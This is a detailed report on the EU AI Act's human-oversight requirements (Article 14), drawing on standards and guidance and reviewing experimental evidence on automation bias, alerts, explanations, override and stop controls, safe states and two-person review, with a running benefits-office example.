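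Once published, the standard would create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission reviews it against the Act and cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. The exact wording on interfaces and bias testing could therefore matter a great deal. If the final test for automation bias is easy to pass, a market surveillance authority would have to show that the official's screen is inadequate even though the provider followed the standard.

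So far the Commission has cited one standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December. The standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, so the aid company can use it to show that its internal procedures are sound, but not that its screen meets Article 14.

The development of these standards has also drawn criticism. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

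### Commission guidelines and the international draft

The European Commission has so far concentrated on which systems are high-risk. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) interpret Article 6 of the Act. Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that guidance on compliance will follow separately. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned two more sets of guidelines for 2026, one on the high-risk requirements and one on the obligations of providers and deployers. These are the most obvious place for an official explanation of "appropriate human-machine interface tools", but neither set appears to be out yet.

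According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's classification draft treats several connected AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Suppose one model reads the family's payslips and another calculates the aid. It would follow that the official must be able to oversee both models together. A screen that shows only the final calculation could hide a misread payslip.

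Outside the EU's system, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC have drafted ISO/IEC 42105, whose title describes it as guidance for human oversight of AI systems. Comments on the draft closed on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). The standard may help designers, but following it would not in itself give a provider a presumption of conformity under the Act. European standards bodies can adopt an international standard as their own, and the European Commission prefers to build on such standards where they fit. Where they don't, it asks for new ones, as it did for quality management because the existing international standard's aims and definitions didn't match the Act's.

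### How the documents compare

The two fullest documents both follow Article 14(4) and cover largely the same subjects. The table matches the draft's headings to the five abilities by subject.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | AESIA's guide | Headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Natural-language information on accuracy, consistency and policy compliance | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring |
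| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Forced-error mode, training | Awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias |
| (c) Interpret outputs | General to particular, adapted language, counterfactuals | Output interpretation support, training material |
| (d) Decide against the output | Approval in advance or later reversal | Disregard, override, reverse |
| (e) Intervene or stop | Immediate deactivation, business continuity plan | Safe state transition |

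Both documents treat automation bias as something to test for, not just warn about. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's view that a notice on the login page is not enough, although neither document can settle what the Act requires.

AESIA and the draft differ most visibly in how they organise oversight. AESIA starts from whether a person acts before or after the system's decision, and prefers that they act before it. The titles of the draft's three categories don't mention prior approval, and its headings don't use the phrases "in the loop" or "on the loop". The clauses themselves may still provide for prior approval, so the headings don't show that the drafters reject AESIA's preference. Until the final text is available, a provider that designs only for case-by-case approval takes a risk, because it may also need alerts and a way to review past cases.

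The Spanish guide also calls for the system to give explanations to families and patients, a wider audience than the "designated persons" and, for biometric systems, "manual reviewers" named in the draft's headings. An explanation for the family can still support oversight. For example, a mother who learns that the software left out her eldest child can tell the office, and her objection may reach the official before any alert does.

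AESIA sets no performance threshold. It doesn't specify what share of forced errors people must catch, how many correct outputs they may reject, or how many cases a test needs. No heading in the draft standard mentions a threshold, though the clause on bias testing could contain one. For now, a provider has to choose its own pass mark and justify it in the technical documentation.

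## Which features help an overseer notice a wrong output instead of accepting it?

AESIA's guide and the draft standard leave most choices about the screen to the provider. In the family-aid case, the official can replace €310 with €420 only if she notices that the software has missed the eldest child.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this noticing as a search for cues. Their framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, lists three preconditions for successful monitoring:

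- The information is available. The date of the household record is on the screen while the official has the file open.
- The overseer detects it. She notices that the record is fourteen months old, although the date is one line among thirty.
- The overseer interprets it correctly. She realises that an old record may leave out a child, and phones the mother.

A feature can help with one precondition and harm another. For example, showing twenty extra facts on the screen makes more information available but makes the important line harder to spot.

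### How often people accept a wrong output

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists' readings. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect without removing it. These figures don't carry over directly to practice, because a real product that was wrong in three cases out of ten would probably not stay in use for long.

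In a randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. With AI they made 290 errors. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the same clinician gave the right answer without it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for oversight, cites the study as an example of Article 14(4)(b) failing.

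Bauer's reading is too pessimistic. The 45.5% is a share of the errors that remained after the AI had removed most of them. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, and 833 wrong diagnoses were corrected, about six for each of the 132 that went from right to wrong. Some of those 132 may also be ordinary inconsistency. In roughly 0.8% of the 8,000 readings, clinicians moved from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong, so people evidently change their minds on a second reading for other reasons. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, the clinician ended up wrong about a quarter of the time, which is a more useful figure for oversight. In interviews afterwards, none of the clinicians believed that the AI had misled them.

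*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. With the same set-up but pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro et al. suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

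An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people or AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong. The estimated loss is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons.

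Neither analysis measures how many wrong outputs people caught. But they suggest that if the benefits office's software calculates aid better than the official does, her changes will help only when something shows her which proposals to doubt.

### Availability: what the screen has to show

Information the software doesn't have can help an overseer notice a wrong output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. For the aid software, the interface could show contextual information, such as the mother's letter and notes of earlier phone calls, beside the proposal. This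 is a simple feature, but the radiology result gives it better support than many more sophisticated ones have.

An interface can also leave out how often the system is wrong. Officials in Catalonia use RisCanvi, software that assesses whether prison inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that shows officials an assessment and two buttons, one to confirm it and one to change it. Officials disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the inmates it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend, and the interface doesn't show this. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since the 3.2% presumably covers every risk level and the software may be right about most low-risk inmates. But an official who knew the 18% figure would have a good reason to read the files of "high-risk"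 inmates more closely.

A general warning that the AI makes errors does seem to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 paper, describes three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples. In the first, 64 people learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 learned that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 learned nothing about its accuracy. The researchers conclude that a warning makes people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. This finding is more favourable to warnings than Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism of the login-page notice. However, participants judged only 60 cases with the AI's advice, while a benefits official would see the same warning every day for years.

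#### Displays of uncertainty

A confidence display shows how certain the system is about each output. The aid software might show "€310, low confidence" or a range such as "€310 to €430". This is meant to make the official more doubtful of the weaker proposals. It depends on the confidence levels being accurate, so that proposals marked 90% turn out right about nine times in ten.

Even a valid confidence figure may not be enough to help an overseer notice a wrong output. In the knee study, the screen showed the AI's confidence with a coloured bar, and the researchers had told the clinicians not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. When the AI's confidence was only 25%, the clinicians still did worse with it than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 analysis that showing confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

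The provider could instead withhold uncertain outputs. The knee researchers estimated the effect by replacing the clinicians' AI-assisted answers with their unassisted ones for the 16 scans with the riskiest AI diagnoses. The number of cases in which the AI misled a clinician fell from 132 to 77, while the number in which it corrected one fell from 833 to 806. Total errors fell by a modest 8.6%. The researchers used the same data to choose the scans and to calculate the benefit, which makes the benefit look larger, and no clinician worked this way in practice. In the benefits office, the official would find an empty field and have to calculate the amount herself. That would take longer, but she would not be influenced by seeing €310 on the screen.

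#### Dashboards of aggregate patterns

Some errors cannot be detected from any single file. Suppose the software refuses aid to 18% of families with a foreign-born parent and 12% of other families. An official who handles 20 applications from each group in a day would expect three or four refusals in the first group and two or three in the second, a difference she could not tell from chance. Over 1,000 applications from each group, the software would refuse 180 in the first and 120 in the second, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

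A dashboard adds up outputs over time and compares groups, districts or months. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring fairness between groups as longer-term oversight, which uses days or weeks of data and may be done by someone other than the person who checks individual outputs.

The gap doesn't prove unfairness, because families with a foreign-born parent may more often fail to meet a legal residence requirement. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, compares the refusal rates themselves, so here it shows a difference of six percentage points. Equalised odds, another common measure, compares how the system treats people whose correct result is the same, for example how often it refuses families who are entitled to aid. Narayanan (2025) points out in *Designing for Ethical AI* that no system can satisfy all such measures at once when the underlying rates differ between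 groups. A dashboard with only one fairness figure therefore hides the choice of measure, which the overseer may need to know about.

Narayanan examined eight tools that build prediction models automatically and ran them on hiring data. Very few had dashboards with group measures, and only a few gave visible alerts or explanations about fairness. This audit of products shows that such dashboards are rare, but not whether people who have them catch more unfair outputs. The main argument for dashboards is the arithmetic above, which is hard to dispute. Without aggregate data, the official cannot see the pattern. But by the time the gap is clear, the office has already refused the 180 families and will have to reopen their cases.

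### Detection: alerts and queues

An alert is meant to draw the overseer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. For example, a second program might compare each output with similar cases, or check it against fixed rules, and mark it in red if it doesn't fit. Whether alerts help depends heavily on how rare errors are.

Suppose the aid software produces 10,000 proposals and 1% of them are wrong. The alert flags 90% of the wrong proposals and 5% of the correct ones.

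| | Wrong proposals | Correct proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, flag wrong proposals. The alert fires on a small share of the correct proposals, but these outnumber the wrong ones 99 to 1.

For the office, this is still a big improvement. If each check takes five minutes, reviewing all 10,000 proposals would take 833 hours, while reviewing the 585 alerts takes 49 hours and can find 90 of the 100 errors. But the official spends about 41 of those 49 hours on proposals that turn out to be correct, and because roughly six out of every seven alerts are false, she learns to disregard the red marks. If she starts dismissing half of the alerts unread, she will catch about 45 errors instead of 90. The review *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes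 this as alert fatigue, in which clinicians ignore important alerts because there are too many false ones.

The unmarked files create a separate problem. Only one in about 940 contains an error, so the official will quickly learn that she can confirm them without reading and nearly always be right. She will then not read the files of the ten families whose errors the alert missed.

The provider can improve the alert much more by making it fire less often on correct proposals than by making it catch more errors. If it caught all 100 errors but still fired on 5% of correct proposals, 17% of alerts would point to real errors. If it still caught 90 but fired on only 1% of correct proposals, there would be 189 alerts and 48% of them would be real. An alert that fires less often usually also misses more errors, so the provider has to choose a balance. A claim that an alert "catches 90% of errors"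 is a poor guide to whether officials will keep reading it. Officials also need to know what share of alerts will be real at the error rate they can expect in their own office.

False alerts can mislead people as well as waste their time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to read twenty brain scans with and without AI software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Half of the scans had at least one false mark. Inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of these scans as unremarkable when they saw the false marks, down from 63.3% without the software. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Each experience group was tiny, so the exact percentages mean little. In the aid case, an official might similarly lower a correct amount because the screen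 shows it in red.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, reports that a correct alert helps junior doctors most, but an incorrect one can also harm them most. Emergency specialists in the study also gained a lot on subtle cases, so alerts can be useful to experienced staff too. An alert can prevent some of the harm from incorrect alerts by giving a reason the official can check, such as "income 40% below last year's record", instead of only a red mark.

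#### What a queue does to the people who read it

A prioritised queue puts the most doubtful cases at the top or sorts cases into groups. It is supposed to save the overseer's best attention for the cases that need it. People also see the label on each case before they open it, and that label can change how they handle the case.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a worklist that showed which examinations the AI had classified as normal and let radiologists read these one after another in a separate tab. Some radiologists read all the "normal" cases in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, because suspicious cases often went to a joint conference, where it was easier to display everyone's notes if all readers had used the same viewer. This was common enough that the researchers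 had to change their analysis plan.

The AI features were missing for many of the examinations that the AI had not classified as normal, because two programs didn't work well together. A provider who tests the screen with only one case open would never find this problem. A "routine" tab creates a similar risk for the benefits office. If the software miscalculates a family's amount and also sorts the file under "routine", the sorting hides the miscalculation.

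### Interpretation: explanations of single outputs

An explanation is supposed to let the overseer judge whether there are good reasons for an output. A local explanation covers an individual output, for example by marking the suspicious area of an image, while a global explanation covers how the system reaches its outputs in general.

RSNA, the North American society of radiologists, reports an experiment that tested local and global explanations of AI advice on radiologists and other doctors. When the advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Doctors with local explanations tended to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right.

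When the AI was wrong, doctors in both groups were also wrong about three times in four, and the 2.5-point difference between the groups is too small to support a strong conclusion. Local explanations raise average accuracy because doctors accept correct advice more readily. On these figures, they give the higher average unless the AI is wrong more than 75% of the time, so a provider who looked only at average accuracy would choose them.

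The radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar pattern. Participants received a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that influenced the AI, and a yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Participants had seen both kinds of feedback by the end, so these figures don't isolate the heatmap's effect, but the heatmap did not stop wrong advice from lowering the students' accuracy.

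Explanations often fail to expose errors, and a likely reason is that checking them takes too much work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier experiments and reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. It also reports that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong recommendations.

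This supports Urquhart and colleagues' preference for explanations that the official can act on, and it adds the condition that they take little effort to check. She can compare "two children at home" with the mother's letter in seconds, but she would have to repeat the whole calculation to check that income had a weight of 0.41.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a well-written but incorrect rationale from a language model can hide the model's error, and recommends matching the form of support to the task. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of the roles people give language models, cites evidence that explanations lead users to overestimate the models' accuracy. An aid system that writes three confident sentences about each family could therefore be harder to oversee than one that only lists the records it used.

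Two large syntheses seem to disagree: Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that explanations made no significant difference, while Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. The 2026 result compares people who have AI with people who don't, and is described as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. It is also compatible with the radiology results. If the AI is usually better than the person, an explanation that persuades people to accept every output will raise their average score, even though they will also accept every wrong output.

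### Interpretation: who judges first

The software in the family-aid case shows its proposal before the official has thought about the family. Agudo and colleagues say this is the usual order in public offices. It encourages anchoring, the tendency to start from the first number one sees and adjust it too little. The official could instead enter her own amount before seeing the proposal.

Agudo and colleagues ran two simulated court experiments to test whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after giving their own judgement. In the first, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Half saw the AI's assessment before judging and half saw it afterwards. The AI was right in the first two cases but contradicted the evidence in the third, where people who saw its assessment first judged less accurately.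 The participants were members of the public who each saw only one wrong output, so the experiment can't show how professionals behave after months with a system. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, about the ingredients of meals, which had a similar result, although neither order completely removed automation bias.

Evidence from shopping also supports this. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and other customers' reviews of a product. The summary influenced their opinions more when they saw it first, while the customers' reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second.

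*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 American physicians working on difficult diagnostic cases, did not find that answering before seeing the AI's opinion improved scores. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

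These results can both be true. The third case in the court experiment measures what happens when the AI is wrong, while the AI in the medical trial scored nearly 90% on its own, so following it was usually a good idea. Judging first protects against wrong outputs but may lose some of the benefit of correct ones. The protection matters more for Article 14, which is about the risks that remain when a system errs. A provider should still measure how many correct amounts officials reject when they judge first.

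In the same trial, physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers often influenced its own. A second opinion of this kind may confirm the official's mistake, so the aid software should calculate its amount before it receives hers.

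Even people who judge first don't stay with their judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the AI's figure divided by the distance between the two figures:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

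A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure. The average was 0.51, and the AI's figure influenced people more under time pressure. If the official first calculated €420, saw €310 and gave the software that much weight, she would settle on about €364. Moving halfway can be sensible for an estimate of tumour cells, where both figures are uncertain. It would make no sense for aid, because the child either lives at home or doesn't, and €364 is wrong in both cases. When the amounts differ, the screen should therefore show which records or assumptions differ, so that the official looks for the fact that decides the amount.

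*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* used a stricter version of the same idea. Two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. The output appeared only if they had decided not to recall a woman whom the AI would have recalled. A panel of senior readers then looked at the areas the AI had marked. This design avoids anchoring in the original decision and limits alerts to real disagreements. It can find missed cancers but not unnecessary recalls, and it takes a lot of staff time because people do all the original work. A benefits office might use it for proposed refusals and let officials see the software's amount first in routine renewals.

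### Interpretation: prompts that force the person to think

Asking for a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person reason about the case. Others are a compulsory delay, a checklist, or a field where the person must say why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. It also reports an earlier finding that people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken than when they only received explanations. Users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

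Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The paper notes that the more favourable results come from single decisions. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, including through alert fatigue among physicians.

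These failures are easy to imagine in the benefits office. The official has forty files to finish, and each asks her to type a reason for accepting the proposal. By the third day she is typing "ok". The office now has a written record that she considered every case, although the record shows only that she filled in the field. (Boredom and incentives of this kind are largely beyond what an interface can fix.)

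A provider can reduce the burden by using the prompt rarely and making it specific. For example, the prompt could ask "Does the eldest child live at home?" only when the household record is more than a year old. A general question such as "Have you considered whether this proposal is correct?" is less useful because almost everyone will answer yes. No experiment described here tested this design, but it combines two findings that have some support: forcing can help in single decisions, and people check when checking is easy.

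### How the features compare

Most of the experiments come from medicine, and many lasted only one session, so the ratings below are less certain for a benefits office than for a radiology department. The letters refer to the abilities in Article 14(4): (a) understanding and monitoring the system, (b) remaining aware of automation bias, (c) interpreting the output and (d) deciding against it. None of these features lets the overseer intervene in or stop the system, which is ability (e), although alerts and dashboards can show when this is needed.

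| Feature | Ability served | Strength of evidence | Known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual information the AI lacks | (c), (d) | Moderate: it improved performance in one experiment with professionals | More to read in each case |
| General warning about errors | (b) | Moderate: three short experiments, none in daily work | May encourage people to reject correct outputs |
| Confidence display | (c) | Weak: no significant effect in the 2024 synthesis | People may follow wrong outputs marked as uncertain |
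| Withholding uncertain outputs | (b) | Weak: a simulation only | Loses some correct advice and takes more time |
| Dashboard of aggregate patterns | (a) | Strong in principle, but little testing with overseers | Shows harm late, and one fairness measure can mislead |
| Alert on doubtful outputs | (a), (d) | Mixed: correct alerts help, false ones mislead | Alert fatigue, and less attention to unmarked cases |
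| Prioritised queue | (a) | Weak: observed in practice, with unplanned effects | People treat cases differently because of the label |
| Explanation of a single output | (c) | Mixed: helps mainly when it makes checking easier | Can increase acceptance of wrong outputs |
| Own judgement before the AI's | (b), (d) | Moderate when the AI is wrong, with no clear overall benefit | Extra work, and may lose some benefit of correct outputs |
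| Other cognitive forcing | (b) | Mixed: success in single decisions, failure in psychiatric risk assessment | Frustration and routine answers |

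## Which controls let an overseer override, reverse or stop a system?

An official who notices that €310 is wrong still needs a way to act on it. Points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), in the European Commission's copy of the Act, list six things she can do. The Act doesn't define the verbs it uses for them, so the distinctions in the table are based on their ordinary meaning.

| Act | In the benefits office | What the interface must offer | What the system behind it must support |
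|---|---|---|---|
| Not use | The official calculates one family's aid by hand because the software handles foreign documents badly | A way to finish a file without requesting a proposal | A manual route with the same records and deadlines |
| Disregard | She ignores a fraud flag | A way to dismiss the flag | No further effect of the flag, such as a delayed payment |
| Override | She replaces €310 with €420 | A field for her own amount | Priority for her amount in every later step |
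| Reverse | She undoes last month's underpayment | A history of decisions, with a command to undo them | A record of the earlier state, and an effect that someone can undo |
| Intervene | She sends all files with newborn children to manual review | Settings for part of the caseload | Separate treatment of some cases while the rest continue |
| Interrupt | She halts the software | A stop control within reach, and confirmation that it worked | A safe state that doesn't depend on the AI model working properly |

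Many of these acts can fail even when the screen looks right. Suppose the software recalculates every family's aid overnight. If it replaces the official's €420 with €310, her override is lost even though the field accepted it. Similarly, a dismissed fraud flag can remain in another program that had already copied it.

Reversal is the hardest control to support. The office can restore last month's record and pay the missing €110, but it can't undo the late fee that the family's landlord charged. If the housing office used the €310 to calculate a rent subsidy, somebody has to correct the subsidy too, so the system needs a list of everyone who received the output. When an effect can't be undone, as with a letter already sent, a provider shouldn't count an "undo" button as protection and has to give the official a chance to intervene before the letter goes out.

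Point (d) is better read as requiring whichever of the three acts, "disregard, override or reverse", the overseer's foreseeable cases call for, subject to the general qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might argue that the "or" lets it build only one. But the point covers what the overseer can decide "in any particular situation", and different situations call for different acts. For example, an override field cannot reverse a payment that was sent the day before.

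### What counts as a safe state

Stopping a CV-screening tool is fairly harmless because nobody is in danger while recruiters read the applications themselves. In the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues work through, a technician or compliance officer can stop the scoring module, and the hiring manager can assess applicants without it.

Stopping the tool can still cause problems. If the recruiters' list shows only applicants with a score, those the tool has not yet scored disappear from view. Any rejection emails already waiting in an outbox still go out after the halt. A safe state here means that unscored applications stay visible, no automatic rejection is sent, and the employer extends any deadline that would otherwise pass.

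Stopping an insulin pump is much riskier. Many people with type 1 diabetes use a pump controlled by a glucose sensor and an algorithm. The pump delivers only rapid-acting insulin, so users have no long-acting insulin to rely on if it stops. According to *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents*, blood glucose can rise sharply and ketones (acids that build up when the body lacks insulin) can develop within four to six hours of an interruption. *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* limits disconnection to one hour, and designers should plan for this shorter time.

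"Stop" could mean at least three things on such a device:

- **Stop the algorithm.** The user switches to manual mode. As *Diabetes and technology* describes it, the sensor and pump no longer communicate and the pump works on its own.
- **Suspend the insulin for a limited time.** Some pumps do this automatically when glucose is low and the user ignores the alarm. *Severe Hypoglycemia* gives a maximum of two hours, after which the pump resumes its programmed rate.
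- **Stop the pump altogether.** The patient then needs insulin from another source, within an hour according to *Diabetes and technology*. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a British guideline, notes that users should keep their old insulin pens for such emergencies.

Which of these is safe depends on the patient's current glucose. Continuing at the programmed rate is sensible if the algorithm has failed and glucose is normal, but dangerous if glucose is falling fast. A single button marked "Stop" would therefore be a poor design. The user needs to see what will continue after she presses it, how long that is safe, and what she must do before that time runs out.

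### A time budget for intervening

A stop control also has to work fast enough. Suppose the benefits office lets the software pay routine renewals by itself, and it sends each payment 30 seconds after calculating the amount. When an amount looks odd, the warning takes 5 seconds to reach the official's screen. She needs 8 seconds to notice it, 20 to understand it and 4 to press the button:

5 + 8 + 20 + 4 = 37 seconds

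The money leaves 7 seconds before she can stop it, even though she did everything right.

The simplest remedy is to hold the payment for longer. Seven extra seconds would barely be enough, and if 37 seconds is her average, she would still be late roughly half the time. The provider should plan for a slow response, such as from an official who is on the phone. A monthly renewal can wait an hour, so a long hold would not harm the family. The provider also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the system pause rather than proceed, which suits a payment but would be a bad rule for a pump.

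Even with an instant alert, the official would need 32 seconds, two more than she has. An earlier warning would have to come before the 30 seconds begin, which requires prediction. Air traffic control depends on prediction because nobody can pause an aircraft in flight, and Gaube and colleagues describe tools that predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead. Understanding takes up the largest share of the official's time, at 20 seconds, so a clearer alert may save more time than a faster one. If it cut those 20 seconds to 12, she would finish in 29, with one second to spare.

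The provider can also limit what the software may do alone. The software might pay automatically only when the amount matches last month's, and leave every change to an official. A late reaction would then matter less, because a wrong payment could only repeat an amount someone had already accepted.

Sometimes harm occurs before a person can use any of these controls. They can't make oversight of that harm effective, so the provider needs automatic limits, like the pump's own suspension when glucose is low. People can still set the limits beforehand, review what happened and halt the system before it repeats the error. For systems of several interacting models or agents, Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible and point to guardrails that developers build in before deployment. If the possible harm is serious and automatic limits can't contain it, it is sensible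 not to let the system act by itself.

### Friction in overriding

Friction is the extra effort an interface adds to a choice. If the official can accept €310 with one click but must write a paragraph to change it, the interface favours acceptance, especially when she has thirty files left. Friction also makes the office's statistics harder to interpret, since a low override rate may only mean that overriding takes too much effort.

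There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. *SimClinician* (2025) simulated psychologists' choices in a test environment for mental health diagnosis. Adding a single confirmation click raised acceptance and lowered overrides under every decision policy tried. However, the simulation assumed that the click makes it harder to depart from the AI's output, so the result follows from that assumption and isn't evidence of how real psychologists behave.

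Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who use a risk score to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. Staff followed the score less often when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. So requiring approval doesn't always stop people from overriding a wrong score, but staff might have corrected more wrong scores without that requirement.

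Making overrides as easy as possible may not be right either. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time, while other studies found frequent overrides. It also describes an analysis in which judges' deviations may have come from bias against Black defendants. Written reasons for overrides make such patterns easier to find. They also give a family something to contest and can show the provider which cases its software handles badly.

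The office can keep asking for reasons while removing most of the pressure to accept the software's proposal. The official's €420 could take effect at once, with the reason due by the end of the day. Choosing from a short list ("missing child", "old income record", "other") would take seconds, and the answers would be easier to count than free text. The office could also base the requirement on what is at stake, so that any decision that leaves a family without its main income would need a reason, even when the official accepts the proposal. These are design suggestions, and a provider would have to test whether officials choose "other" every time.

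### Two people, two judgements

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) bars the deployer from acting on a match, such as one between a visitor's face and a photo on a list, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This deliberately makes a match harder to accept, because an error could lead staff to detain the wrong person.

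The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't make that judgement itself because it is short of staff. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so officers need to be able to interpret a match and reject it.

The value of a second person depends on the word "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and copies it 80% of the time. The share that gets through rises to 8.2%:

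0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.082

That is barely better than one reviewer. To keep the second judgement independent, an interface can have each reviewer log in separately and see the two photos without the other's answer, and preferably without the system's confidence score. It can require each reviewer to choose "same person", "different person" or "can't tell" before it reveals anything else. The system can also block any action on the match until it has two confirmations, without asking new reviewers until two of them happen to agree.

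The reviewers' decisions will still be partly dependent even if neither sees the other's answer, because both may be looking at the same blurred image. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk in their hiring case, where two designated overseers could each leave responsibility to the other. A second check also leaves more correct matches unconfirmed. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of correct matches, the pair will fail to confirm almost 10% of them.

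### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a series of actions with little or no human input between them. In the benefits office, an agent might look up the parents' income, update the family's file, send the mother a letter and schedule a payment. Correcting the final amount may not be enough, because the letter has already gone out.

Most of the evidence on overseeing agents comes from programmers, who can usually judge commands better than a benefits official could. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, monitor it live and review the result afterwards. Article 14 allows all four, but products have relied heavily on prompts that ask for permission before the agent acts.

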